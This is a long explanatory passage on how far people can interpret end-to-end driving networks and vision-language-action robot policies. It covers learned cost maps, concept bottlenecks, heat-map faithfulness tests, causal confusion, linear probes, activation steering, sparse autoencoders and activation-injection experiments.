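The two designs have since merged. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters. Its vision-language part trains on FAST tokens, and an action expert with 860 million parameters uses that part's activations to produce the movement. The expert's training errors do not alter the vision-language part, and the paper reports that this part learns more stably from tokens.

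### Who runs such policies in late 2026

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0 and π0.7, announced a beta service on 13 October 2026 that lets customers adapt its latest models with their own data and run them on their own robots from the cloud. Some of its models are already in use. A maker of packaging robots writes on the Physical Intelligence website that autonomous performance at its customers' sites has improved considerably with successive models. This partner's testimonial is good evidence that commercial robots run VLAs, but weaker evidence of how well they work.

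The best-known end-to-end system on the road is Tesla's supervised driver-assistance software. According to the release notes for version 12, from early 2024, a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The notes don't establish whether the network also outputs objects or occupied space, or what later versions contain. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use end-to-end software from the British company Wayve in cars from its 2027 financial year. Waymo's robotaxis mix learned and structured parts.

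The label "end-to-end" therefore doesn't rule out stages that people can read, even when a network is trained as one piece. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a spectrum from structured pipelines to fully learned systems and notes that engineers often combine the two.

### Planning over a learned cost map

The Neural Motion Planner, which Zeng and colleagues at Uber's self-driving group published in 2019, outputs a map of costs instead of an action. From laser scans and a detailed road map, the network gives every patch of ground a cost at each of several moments over the next few seconds. Separate software generates many paths the car could physically follow, adds up the costs along each, and chooses the cheapest:

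cost of path = c(x₁, y₁, 1) + c(x₂, y₂, 2) + … + c(x_T, y_T, T).

In the scene with the braking car, the total cost might be 1 + 4 + 20 = 25 for keeping the same speed and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for braking, so the car brakes. A person can see that the 20 comes from the patch just behind the car in front, three steps ahead.

Training compares the human driver's path with the alternatives, so nobody has to specify a score for each patch. It adjusts the network until the human path scores better than the others by a margin, which is larger for paths that stray further from the human one or break traffic rules.

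The claim that this map explains the choice is well supported, because the planner has no other basis for ranking the paths. Raising the cost of one patch changes the total of every path that crosses it, and anyone can redo the sum. But the map doesn't show why a patch has a high cost. A car may be there, the patch may be pavement, or human drivers may rarely go there. Unlike a distance, a cost has no true value that a laser scanner could check. The car also can't take an evasive path that the software never generated, however low its cost would have been.

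The network also draws boxes around other road users and predicts their movements. These outputs come from the same internal layers as the costs, but the planner doesn't use them. A box around a braking car next to a patch of high cost looks like the reason the planner chose to brake. However, the network could give the patch a high cost without drawing the box, or draw the box without giving the patch a high cost. Members of the same group changed this in P3, a 2020 system whose planner calculates part of each path's cost from the same predicted occupancy that a person sees.

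### Detection, map and occupancy outputs

Many driving networks now have such auxiliary outputs. The standard example is UniAD, from *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2023). It has parts for tracking objects, mapping lanes, predicting motion, predicting occupancy and planning, which are trained together so that the earlier parts support planning. This requires labels for all these tasks, which removes much of the saving in labelling that made end-to-end training attractive.

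The parts of UniAD mostly pass one another lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, even though the system looks modular. Software decodes these numbers into boxes and lane lines for training and display. The planner receives the undecoded numbers and can also use the network's general view of the scene from above. If the display shows the car in front 18 metres away, the plan may be based on that distance, on something else in the same numbers, or on information that bypassed the tracker.

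UniAD's occupancy output has a more definite role. After the planner proposes a path, an optimisation step moves it away from places the network predicts will be occupied. If the path bends away from a cyclist at this step, the predicted occupancy caused the bend, but it doesn't explain why the planner proposed the original path.

PARA-Drive (Weng and colleagues, 2024) runs several of these tasks side by side, so engineers can switch off some of the readable outputs while the car is driving to save computing time, and the planner still works. An output that can be switched off without changing the plan can't have caused that plan. It may still have helped in training, because learning to predict lanes and vehicles shapes the internal layers that the planner shares. In that case, it would help explain why the network drives well in general, but not why it braked at a particular moment.

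A readable display can also be based on values closer to the driving decision. In *Self-Supervised Interpretable Sensorimotor Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, Seong and Shim (2024) built a network for a small robot car that drives along corridors. Its planning part produces a list of numbers that its control part uses to calculate steering and throttle. After training, Seong and Shim fitted a simple classifier to the same numbers to report a probability for each manoeuvre, such as "left turn" or "avoid collision". The controller never uses the classifier's output, so adding it doesn't reduce driving performance, as Seong and Shim stress. But the controller also receives the camera features directly, so it could turn left for reasons that the planning numbers don't contain.

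π0.7 has readable inputs to which the same doubt applies. A higher-level model can give it a short written subtask, such as opening the fridge door, and another model can generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Ai and colleagues trained it with each of these randomly left out, so that it could also work without them. The robot may follow the picture closely, or it may act mainly on what its cameras show.

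Pomerleau's test with the laser image would help tell these cases apart. An engineer can delete the braking car from the readable output and recompute the plan with everything else unchanged. If the new plan still includes braking, the displayed detection wasn't necessary for the decision. If it doesn't, the original plan depended on the detection, at least in that scene.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

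In a concept bottleneck, one network estimates a list of named concepts, and a second model makes the decision using only that list. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) sets out the general method. In a car, the concepts might be "vehicle ahead", "red light" and "lane free on the left". If the system wrongly reports a free lane, a person can correct the entry and see what the car would have done.

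Five years earlier, Chen and colleagues had used their 13 indicators as the same kind of bottleneck, with a hand-written controller in place of the second model. Their design has the same limitation, so a car with no concept for pedestrians cannot brake for them.

The second model should not be able to use information that the named concepts leave out, but it sometimes can, because the first model's concept scores can carry extra information. This is called leakage. Suppose engineers train both models together on human driving, with only "vehicle ahead" and "red light" as concepts. The human drivers braked harder when a pedestrian stood at the kerb, so the network can reduce its training error by passing that fact on. The first model might learn to output 0.97 for "vehicle ahead" when there is only a vehicle and 0.93 when there is also a pedestrian. The second model can then learn to brake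 harder at 0.93, even though the display shows "vehicle ahead" in both cases.

A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a number stored with 256 possible values can carry eight, so ten such concepts could leak up to 70 bits of unnamed information. Leakage also makes corrections misleading. An engineer who rounds 0.93 up to 1 believes that she has confirmed the vehicle, but she has deleted the information about the pedestrian.

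Training the two parts separately means the first network is no longer trained to pass extra information through its concept scores, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) showed that the scores can still contain extra information, because a network's confidence in a concept also depends on other details of the image. A second model can learn to use that information.

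Rounding each score to 0 or 1 blocks most of this leakage, but it also discards real uncertainty, so the car treats a 51% chance of a vehicle like a 99% chance. Rounding distances coarsely enough to block leakage may make them useless for steering. Chen and colleagues' design is fairly safe from leakage because they trained the network only to match true distances, and their controller's formula gives the last decimal place no special meaning. If a strict bottleneck drives badly, designers can add an unnamed channel alongside it, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole decision.

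### Nineteen neurons

Lechner and colleagues tried to make the controller itself small enough to inspect. Their 2020 paper, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, describes a lane-keeping network whose control part has 19 neurons and 253 connections, in a layout inspired by a small worm's nervous system. Twelve neurons receive the input, six combine their signals, and one sets the steering.

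Each neuron changes over time according to an equation, so its output depends on recent images as well as the current one. In the closely related "liquid time-constant" form, a neuron's state x follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where f depends on the incoming signals and τ and A are learned constants. The neuron responds at a speed set by τ/(1 + τf). With τ at 1 second, it takes about a second to respond when f is zero and a quarter of a second when f is 3. A neuron can therefore react slowly on a straight road and quickly in a bend.

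A person can plot all 19 neurons during a drive, see which are active in a left-hand bend, and trace every connection to the steering. These neurons control the car, so the plot shows the activity that steers it. Engineers can also analyse a network this small far more thoroughly than a VLA with billions of parameters.

But the 19 neurons receive 32 features from convolutional layers, which process the camera image and contain far more weights than the control part. Nobody assigned those features a meaning, so an engineer might trace a wrong turn to feature 14 and still not know whether it responds to the lane marking, a shadow or a banner beside the track. By contrast, the 29 hidden units in Pomerleau's van were connected directly to the pixels, so he could draw each unit's weights as a picture and see that one of them responded to the left edge of the road. The 19-neuron controller was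 also used only for lane keeping, which doesn't establish that so few neurons could handle a junction.

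## Do heat maps show what the network relied on?

A heat map is a copy of the camera image in which software colours the regions that, by some calculation, mattered most to the network's output. The common methods calculate different things, and their maps only sometimes show what the network relied on. If a car brakes and the map is red over the vehicle in front, a viewer will probably conclude that the car braked because of that vehicle. Engineers can only find out whether that is right by changing something and seeing what the network does.

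### Four ways to make one

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For a network with steering output S, the value for pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ. The calculation used to adjust the weights in training can also produce these values for all pixels at once.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, which produces a set of feature maps. These are small grids of activations that keep the rough layout of the image. The software averages the gradient over each grid, uses the average as that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is coarse because one grid cell covers a large block of the image. The method suits classifiers, where a positive total counts towards a label such as "dog". If a positive steering command means left, dropping the negative totals removes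 whatever pushed the steering to the right, so an engineer needs a second map to see it.

Other maps show attention weights, the proportions in which each patch of the image gathers information from all the patches in an attention layer. The network computes these weights afresh for each image. Seong and Shim's corridor-driving car divides its view into a 6-by-6 grid of patches, which gives a table of 36 by 36 weights. Their software averages each column to get one number per patch, then enlarges the grid of averages to the size of the image, 224 by 224 pixels. The weights record where a layer drew its information from, but not what later layers did with it.

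Occlusion is the simplest method. Software covers one patch of the input at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. This is slow because every patch needs its own run.

### Why the methods disagree

Suppose x is the strength of the evidence for an obstacle and the braking command is f(x) = min(x, 1), where 1 is full braking. At x = 2 the car is braking fully, and slightly more or less evidence would not change that, so the gradient is 0. Removing the evidence lowers the command from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses this function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show why plain gradients can miss an input that matters. Both numbers are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to the present image and occlusion measures the effect of removing the obstacle.

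Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real input:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ f′(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. The choice of baseline matters, though. With a black baseline, any black pixel has x − x′ = 0 and gets no colour, whatever the network does with it. If a network judges distance by the dark shadow under the car in front, the blackest part of that shadow will be blank on the map.

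Occlusion can also miss inputs that the network relied on. Let a and b be the strengths of the two brake lights on the car in front, both equal to 1, and let the braking command be min(a + b, 1). Covering either light alone leaves the command at 1, so occlusion gives both lights a score of zero, although covering both would stop the braking. Integrated gradients gives each light a score of 1/2.

### What PilotNet steered by

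NVIDIA's researchers tested their own maps in this way. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the activations in each of PilotNet's convolutional layers. They enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until they reached the image. A region is therefore bright only if it was active at every level. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars that marked its edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, was not in the training data.

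To check the maps, the team split each image into the highlighted regions, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and the background. They then shifted one part sideways and left the other in place. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the steering depended mostly on something inside the highlighted part. It doesn't show which of the highlighted things mattered, because lane markings and parked cars moved together. The test also lacked a comparison with other regions of the same size, which matters because a 30-pixel margin can include a lot of road. *See like a Robot* (2026) includes such a comparison for a robot arm whose gradient maps highlighted the target object. Covering the objects and the robot lowered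 its success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The arm still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the same mask covered an irrelevant place, and 52.5% of the time when the same number of scattered pixels were covered.

A faithful map can also highlight something the network shouldn't rely on. Before NVIDIA's Las Vegas demonstration, a map might well have highlighted the fencing that the car had come to depend on, and a viewer could easily have accepted the fencing as a sensible road edge.

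### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require judging what a good map looks like. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

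Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel values soon bore no relation to the originals, but a viewer could still make out the bird. This is because the method multiplies by the input, so the image shows through whatever the weights are. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

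A second test used networks that had been trained on shuffled labels and had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had decided the label.

PilotNet's maps would fail the first stages of the weight test because the method uses only the convolutional layers. An engineer could randomise the three layers that turn their features into a steering command, and the map would stay the same even though the car would leave the road. Seong and Shim's attention map has the same problem, because their software computes it before the planning and control parts begin. Such maps show what the early part of a network responds to, but a test like the shifting experiment is needed to connect them to the steering.

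It is less certain which methods pass the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Even a map that passes can colour the wrong region, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

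### Measuring faithfulness on current policies

Researchers now usually score a heat map by changing the image and measuring how the network's output responds. In a deletion test, software removes the top-ranked regions first, and the output should change quickly if the map is accurate. In an insertion test, software adds the top-ranked regions to a blank image, which should soon restore the original output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such measures are not equivalent. In the example above, one brake light does well on insertion because it is enough to cause full braking, but badly on deletion because removing it changes nothing.

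In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on three end-to-end driving planners, including UniAD. Their method searches the six camera images for regions that reproduce the planned path when kept and alter it when removed. On UniAD, it scored 0.78 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.15 for deletion (lower is better). RISE, which masks regions at random, scored 0.74 and 0.34. A more exhaustive search scored 0.88 and 0.15 but took 106 minutes per decision, compared with 21 for the new method, so neither can run while a car is driving. The high scores are also less impressive because the search selects regions by almost the same quantities that the tests measure.

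The maps carried some information about danger. Yang, Liu and colleagues used three statistics from the maps, such as how concentrated the colour was, to predict which planned paths would hit something. Given one path that hit something and one that didn't, the prediction rated the first as riskier about 77% of the time. Predictions based on the number and layout of objects were right 55% to 64% of the time. The map statistics correlated only weakly with the size of the path error, at about 0.3.

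For robot arms, an input's effect on the next movement can be a poor guide to its effect on the task. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, divided 30 simulated tasks into phases and replaced one or more of a VLA's inputs (two cameras, the arm's own state and the instruction) with an average value or an empty instruction during chosen phases. The robot then carried on with the task, so an early mistake changed the later camera images. When they removed the inputs that this method ranked highest, the loss of success scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 when they ranked inputs by the immediate change in action and 0.28 when they ranked them at random. Removing one input in one phase at a time did about as well as the full method, at 0.78. The full method needs 2,688 runs to produce one set of rankings for a task with five phases, which has 20 combinations of phase and input. It also identifies which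 camera mattered and when, but not which part of the picture.

Some papers still draw conclusions from attention maps alone. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that wall tiles and background clutter receive little attention and infers that the model has "strong immunity" to visual distractions. Changing the clutter and running the robot again would test this directly. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses a similar test, covering the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background to check whether the model depends on the highlighted regions.

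A black rectangle placed over part of an image is unlike anything in the training images, so the network may react to the rectangle rather than to the loss of what it covers. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests of this kind often failed to separate genuine maps from randomly generated ones. Rankings also vary somewhat with the covering used. Kim and Park found correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between rankings made with average images, grey, blur and noise. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that an edited image can produce the expected output through different internal processing from the original, which only examining the network's activations could reveal.

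### The lamp on the dashboard

A faithful map can still leave the most important fault hidden. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the driver's recordings can predict braking very accurately from the lamp. It drives badly on the road because the lamp is an effect of braking. The lamp stays dark until something else applies the brakes, but the network brakes only when the lamp is lit. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to use the road and drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's error causal misidentification, or causal confusion.

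They reproduced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the network shown this symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better than the network that wasn't, but scored lower when it played. They found the same pattern in earlier results from a driving simulator. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and needed over twice as many interventions. Tests on recordings therefore give better scores to networks with this fault.

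If the network is braking and the lamp is lit, an occlusion map would colour the lamp, because covering it would weaken the braking command. An engineer who knew how the car was wired would see the problem immediately. The dangerous case is when a pedestrian steps out, the lamp is dark and the car doesn't brake. Covering a dark lamp changes almost nothing, so the map would not colour it, even though the car isn't braking because the lamp is dark.

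A heat map also doesn't distinguish causes from effects. The brake lights of the car in front are also small red lights that tend to be on when a driver brakes, and they are a good reason to brake. If the misleading cue is the car's own past movement, there may be no single place in the image for the map to highlight.

Comparing successes with failures can mislead as well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background went with the horizontal pull. The robot learned to rely on the background and succeeded only 44% of the time. Comparing failed with successful states appeared to implicate the stacked book. Tracing the failures back to particular demonstrations revealed the role of the white background,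 and rebalancing the training data raised success to 84%.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then try different subsets in the environment or ask an expert what to do. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer training away from such cues. A network trained this way would probably produce heat maps that resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is weaker evidence that the network decides as a person would.

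### Changing one thing in the scene

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the scene and measures how the action changes. An engineer could light the dashboard lamp in a picture of an empty road and see whether the network brakes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a similar test for VLAs. Suppose training always paired task A with one irrelevant visual cue and task B with another. The test gives the robot the instruction for A with the cue for B. If the robot attempts B, it is following the cue rather than the instruction.

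Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied the idea to six driving policies, including three VLAs. They removed a pedestrian from real camera images and used software to fill in a plausible background. Separately, they darkened the images to look like night, which should not change the correct path. To check the edits, they ran an independent detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% after removal and in 90% after darkening. They also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road and estimated from the result that editing traces account for 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

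The policies hardly responded to the pedestrians. Yang, Huang and colleagues replayed 246 scenes at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 metres per second. They found 787 cases where the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. Seeing the pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). On another set of images, removing a pedestrian moved the paths less than half as far, on average, as darkening the picture did.

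The comparison with darkening is weaker evidence than it seems, because darkening alters every pixel while removal alters only a small patch. The 1.9% figure doesn't have that weakness, but it comes from open-loop replay, so a policy that would have braked a moment later got no credit. In most scenes the recorded car was standing still, so a policy that also receives earlier images may have had trouble reconciling them with an input speed of 8 metres per second.

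The test also shows which way the path moved, whereas a heat map could colour the pedestrian bright red whether the path moved closer or further away. Yang, Huang and colleagues counted 121 cases in which the path moved. The clearance from the pedestrian increased in 43 and decreased in 42. SimLingo, a policy trained only in simulation, accounts for 32 of the 42 decreases.

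## Can people read a network's internal activations?

An engineer can record every activation in a robot's network, but these are thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can recover quantities from them, such as the height of the gripper, and can change what the robot does by editing the activations. It is harder to show that the network was using the quantity they recovered.

### Linear probes

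A linear probe is a formula that estimates one named quantity from the activations in a layer:

estimate = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot stands for a weighted sum, like the one each unit in a network computes. Engineers leave the robot's network as it is, run it on recordings for which they know the true value, and choose w and b to make the errors small. The extra component that Cheng and colleagues trained for Audi's network works on a similar principle.

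Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted probes to four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens, and the later π0.5. They scored each probe with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. At the best layer, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an R² of 0.53 to 0.99. The robot's next movement was harder to recover, and its scores were about a third lower on recordings from real robots than in simulation.

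OpenVLA received only a camera image and an instruction, so the information about the arm's position must have come from the image. If a model also receives the arm's measured position, a probe may just be recovering that input.

Buurmeijer and colleagues define two properties that a feature, meaning any measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour, can have at a given layer. A feature is observable if a single function, called a probe, can recover its exact value from that layer's activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if a single function can edit those activations so that the robot's behaviour falls within the range for every input. No real probe or edit meets these definitions exactly, so the team reports how accurate the probes are and how often the edits work.

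### Having information and using it

As with the boxes that UniAD displays, a quantity that a probe recovers may have no effect on what the robot does.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that in each of the five VLAs they studied, a probe could identify with over 99% accuracy the kind of instruction the model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one. But when the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

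The policy does use part of the instruction. One set of ten simulated tasks takes place entirely in the same scene, so the goal can't be inferred from the picture. On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.6% of the time with the correct instruction and 5.8% with an empty one. No one could have learned from the probe's accuracy that the goal affects the movement but the word "not" doesn't.

### Steering along a probe's direction

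To find out whether a policy uses a quantity, researchers edit the activations and watch the robot. Buurmeijer and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the probe's estimate to a target:

change = (target − estimate) × w / |w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a layer has two activations, both equal to 1, with weights of 3 and 4, and b is 0. The estimate is then 7. To bring it down to 2, the formula lowers the activations by 0.6 and 0.8, and the new estimate is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.

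This fixes the probe's estimate, but the robot may still do something else, so the team tested π0.5 in closed loop. A real arm had to pick up a mug of coffee, preferably by the handle, because gripping the rim puts a finger in the coffee. It used the handle in 14% of runs without steering, 46% with a reworded instruction and 74% with steering. When the arm had to choose what to put in a blender, steering raised its choice of a banana over a metal fork from 52% to 100% of runs. For an oven, steering raised its choice of a glass bowl over a plastic one from 48% to 100%.

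Each of these percentages comes from 50 runs, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety. Capping the commanded movement also worked well when the goal was simply to limit how high the arm lifted an object. Steering is more useful for a choice between objects, which is hard to express as a limit on movement.

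The results show that the edited direction affects behaviour, but they do not show what it represents. The team fitted the probes to the unsteered runs of the same tasks. A direction that separates banana runs from fork runs could represent the banana or the place where it lay. Grant and colleagues raise this objection to steering single features in general, because an object and its usual position occur together in the training data.

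### Naming vectors by their words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for meanings inside VLAs without using labelled recordings. Part of each layer in a VLA multiplies fixed lists of numbers, called value vectors, each by its own activation, then adds up the results. Software can convert a value vector into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. For one vector in the vision-language model behind π0, the highest scores went to words such as "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

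The team selected vectors whose top words concerned speed or height and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's movements were 27.7% larger on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors produced the smallest steps, but the "high" and "fast" vectors had about the same results as no intervention.

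The real-arm speed test was open-loop. The arm carried out the unmodified model's actions while software recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show whether a slowed arm would still finish the task.

The words also don't reliably predict behaviour. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of similar vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. When Buurmeijer and colleagues tried value vectors on the mug, the arm used the handle more often, in 38% of runs. But in a simulated task with a wine bottle, the vectors reduced use of the preferred grasp from 28% to 3%.

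### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the quantities that somebody thought to label, and a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that extracts recurring patterns without labels. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and then reconstructs h from that list. In the version that Grant and colleagues used,

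z = TopK(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Wᵀz + b,

where ĥ is the reconstruction, W is a table of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry in z is called a feature. Because few features are active at once, researchers hope that each will match something a person can name, such as closing the gripper.

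An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still lose information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's action expert with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. The autoencoder's R² was above 0.95, yet average success on the simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. It had averaged the activations over the 50 actions in a chunk, which removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. With an autoencoder that processed each of the 50 positions separately, success was 81.3%.

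R² can also mislead without any averaging, because it gives most weight to the activations that vary most. Suppose one activation accounts for 96% of the variation in a layer, and another, which controls the gripper, accounts for 4%. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first has an R² of 0.96, but a robot running on its reconstruction may never grasp anything.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, saw a similar failure in OpenVLA even though they processed each token separately. At layer 16 their autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction cut success from 68% to zero. They attribute this to OpenVLA's action tokens, because a small error can select the wrong bin and the mistakes build up from one step to the next. In typical failed runs the arm almost stopped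 moving. The camera image then stopped changing, so the model kept producing the same tiny movements. With π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, success stayed above 95% at all eight layers they tested. Engineers therefore need to run the robot with the reconstruction in place before they draw conclusions from the autoencoder's features.

### Features that change at a grasp or release

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and testing each one on a robot takes many runs. Jin and colleagues used the robot's movements to choose which features to test. Their software finds the points needed to approximate the gripper's path with straight lines, and groups similar points from different runs into events such as a grasp or a release. It then ranks features by how closely changes in their activation coincide with these events.

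The team removed one feature at a time by setting it to zero. In OpenVLA, removing the features that ranked highest on event timing cut average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing the most active features cut it to about 64%, and removing randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. In π0.5's vision-language part, removing a single feature made little difference. In its action expert, removing a top-ranked feature nearly always stopped the robot from completing its task, whichever ranking the team used.

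A feature that changes at a grasp does not necessarily represent grasping. Removing features selected for one task harmed performance on other tasks almost as much as on that one. Many of those features therefore probably contribute to movement in general. In another test, the team amplified a randomly chosen feature by half, and the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher while still succeeding in all 30 trials.

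Häon and colleagues' method therefore assigns a name to a vector before anyone knows how the vector affects the robot. Jin and colleagues' method can show that a feature has an effect, but it doesn't provide a reliable name for the feature. Their software adds written labels to events, but these describe what the robot was doing at the time, and the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

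### Activations from another scene

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy acts on the object it is shown or repeats a movement towards a place it has learned. They recorded a robot's activations during task A. They then gave the robot task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations at every time step:

H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ),

where H is the set of activations, t is the time step and ℓ is the layer. This is called activation injection. In the main π0.5 test they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, which has 18 layers numbered from 0. They reasoned that if these activations represented a task such as picking up a cup, the robot should be able to adapt to the new scene. If they represented a path, it would repeat the path.

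π0.5 followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although its cameras showed the other scene. It completed task B in only 2.6%. The override rate, which measures how often the injected task wins, was 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs), 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

To calculate the rate, software compares the direction of the robot's action with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B:

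Δ = cos(injected action, A's action) − cos(injected action, B's action).

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A step counts for A if Δ is above 0.05 and for B if it is below −0.05. Steps in between are ties, which the main figures leave out. If every step is included and any Δ above zero counts for A, X-VLA's rate drops from 99.8% to 39.5% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 96.4% to 77.9%. Ties made up 60% of X-VLA's steps but only 0.3% of π0.5's, so π0.5's rate is 99.6% either way.

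SmolVLA's low figure combines a rate of 78.6% for injection into the action expert with 25.6% for injection into the vision-language part. π0.5's figure comes from the action expert alone, so 78.6% is the fairer comparison. The software also overwrote only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the model resists injection better. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% on one set of tasks to 33.3% on long tasks. It was only 6.7% with a measure based on the gripper's velocity and with ties included.

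Even for π0.5, a run can follow A's direction at most steps without reproducing A's path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the recorded steps, 70% to 87% of runs still counted as overridden. They also compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, and the robot's path was closer to A's in 87.0% of them.

### Does the policy store coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to positions in the workspace. They tested this on a real arm running π0.5, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they injected activations from the stacking task while the arm was instructed to move the toy, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they did the reverse, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26. With random activations of the same size, the arm did the other task in only 1 of 48 runs, so the effect depends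 on what the activations contain.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been in the recording. In all 50 runs the arm grasped once and released at the recorded position. If another block was in the way, the arm picked it up, and otherwise it closed on nothing.

This is weaker evidence about what the policy stores than it seems, because the injection happens at layer 17, the last layer of the action expert. Once software has overwritten that layer's output, only the final conversion into movement remains, and the current camera image can no longer affect the result. In the real-arm tests, the researchers also reused the random noise from the recorded run. The arm was therefore close to replaying a recording, and would have gone to the old position whether the earlier layers had represented an object or a set of coordinates.

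The unmodified policy went to the moved object, so it was using the object's current position, at least for this task and distance. The injection shows that the last layers' activations are enough to determine the movement and that nothing after them corrects it for a new scene. It does not show how the earlier layers computed that movement.

Other evidence does suggest that π0.5 depends too much on position. Its success falls sharply on benchmarks that move objects. On one simulated task, it failed from 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring series. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might be using positions relative to the rest of the scene rather than fixed workspace coordinates. Shifting the entire simulated world would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try it.

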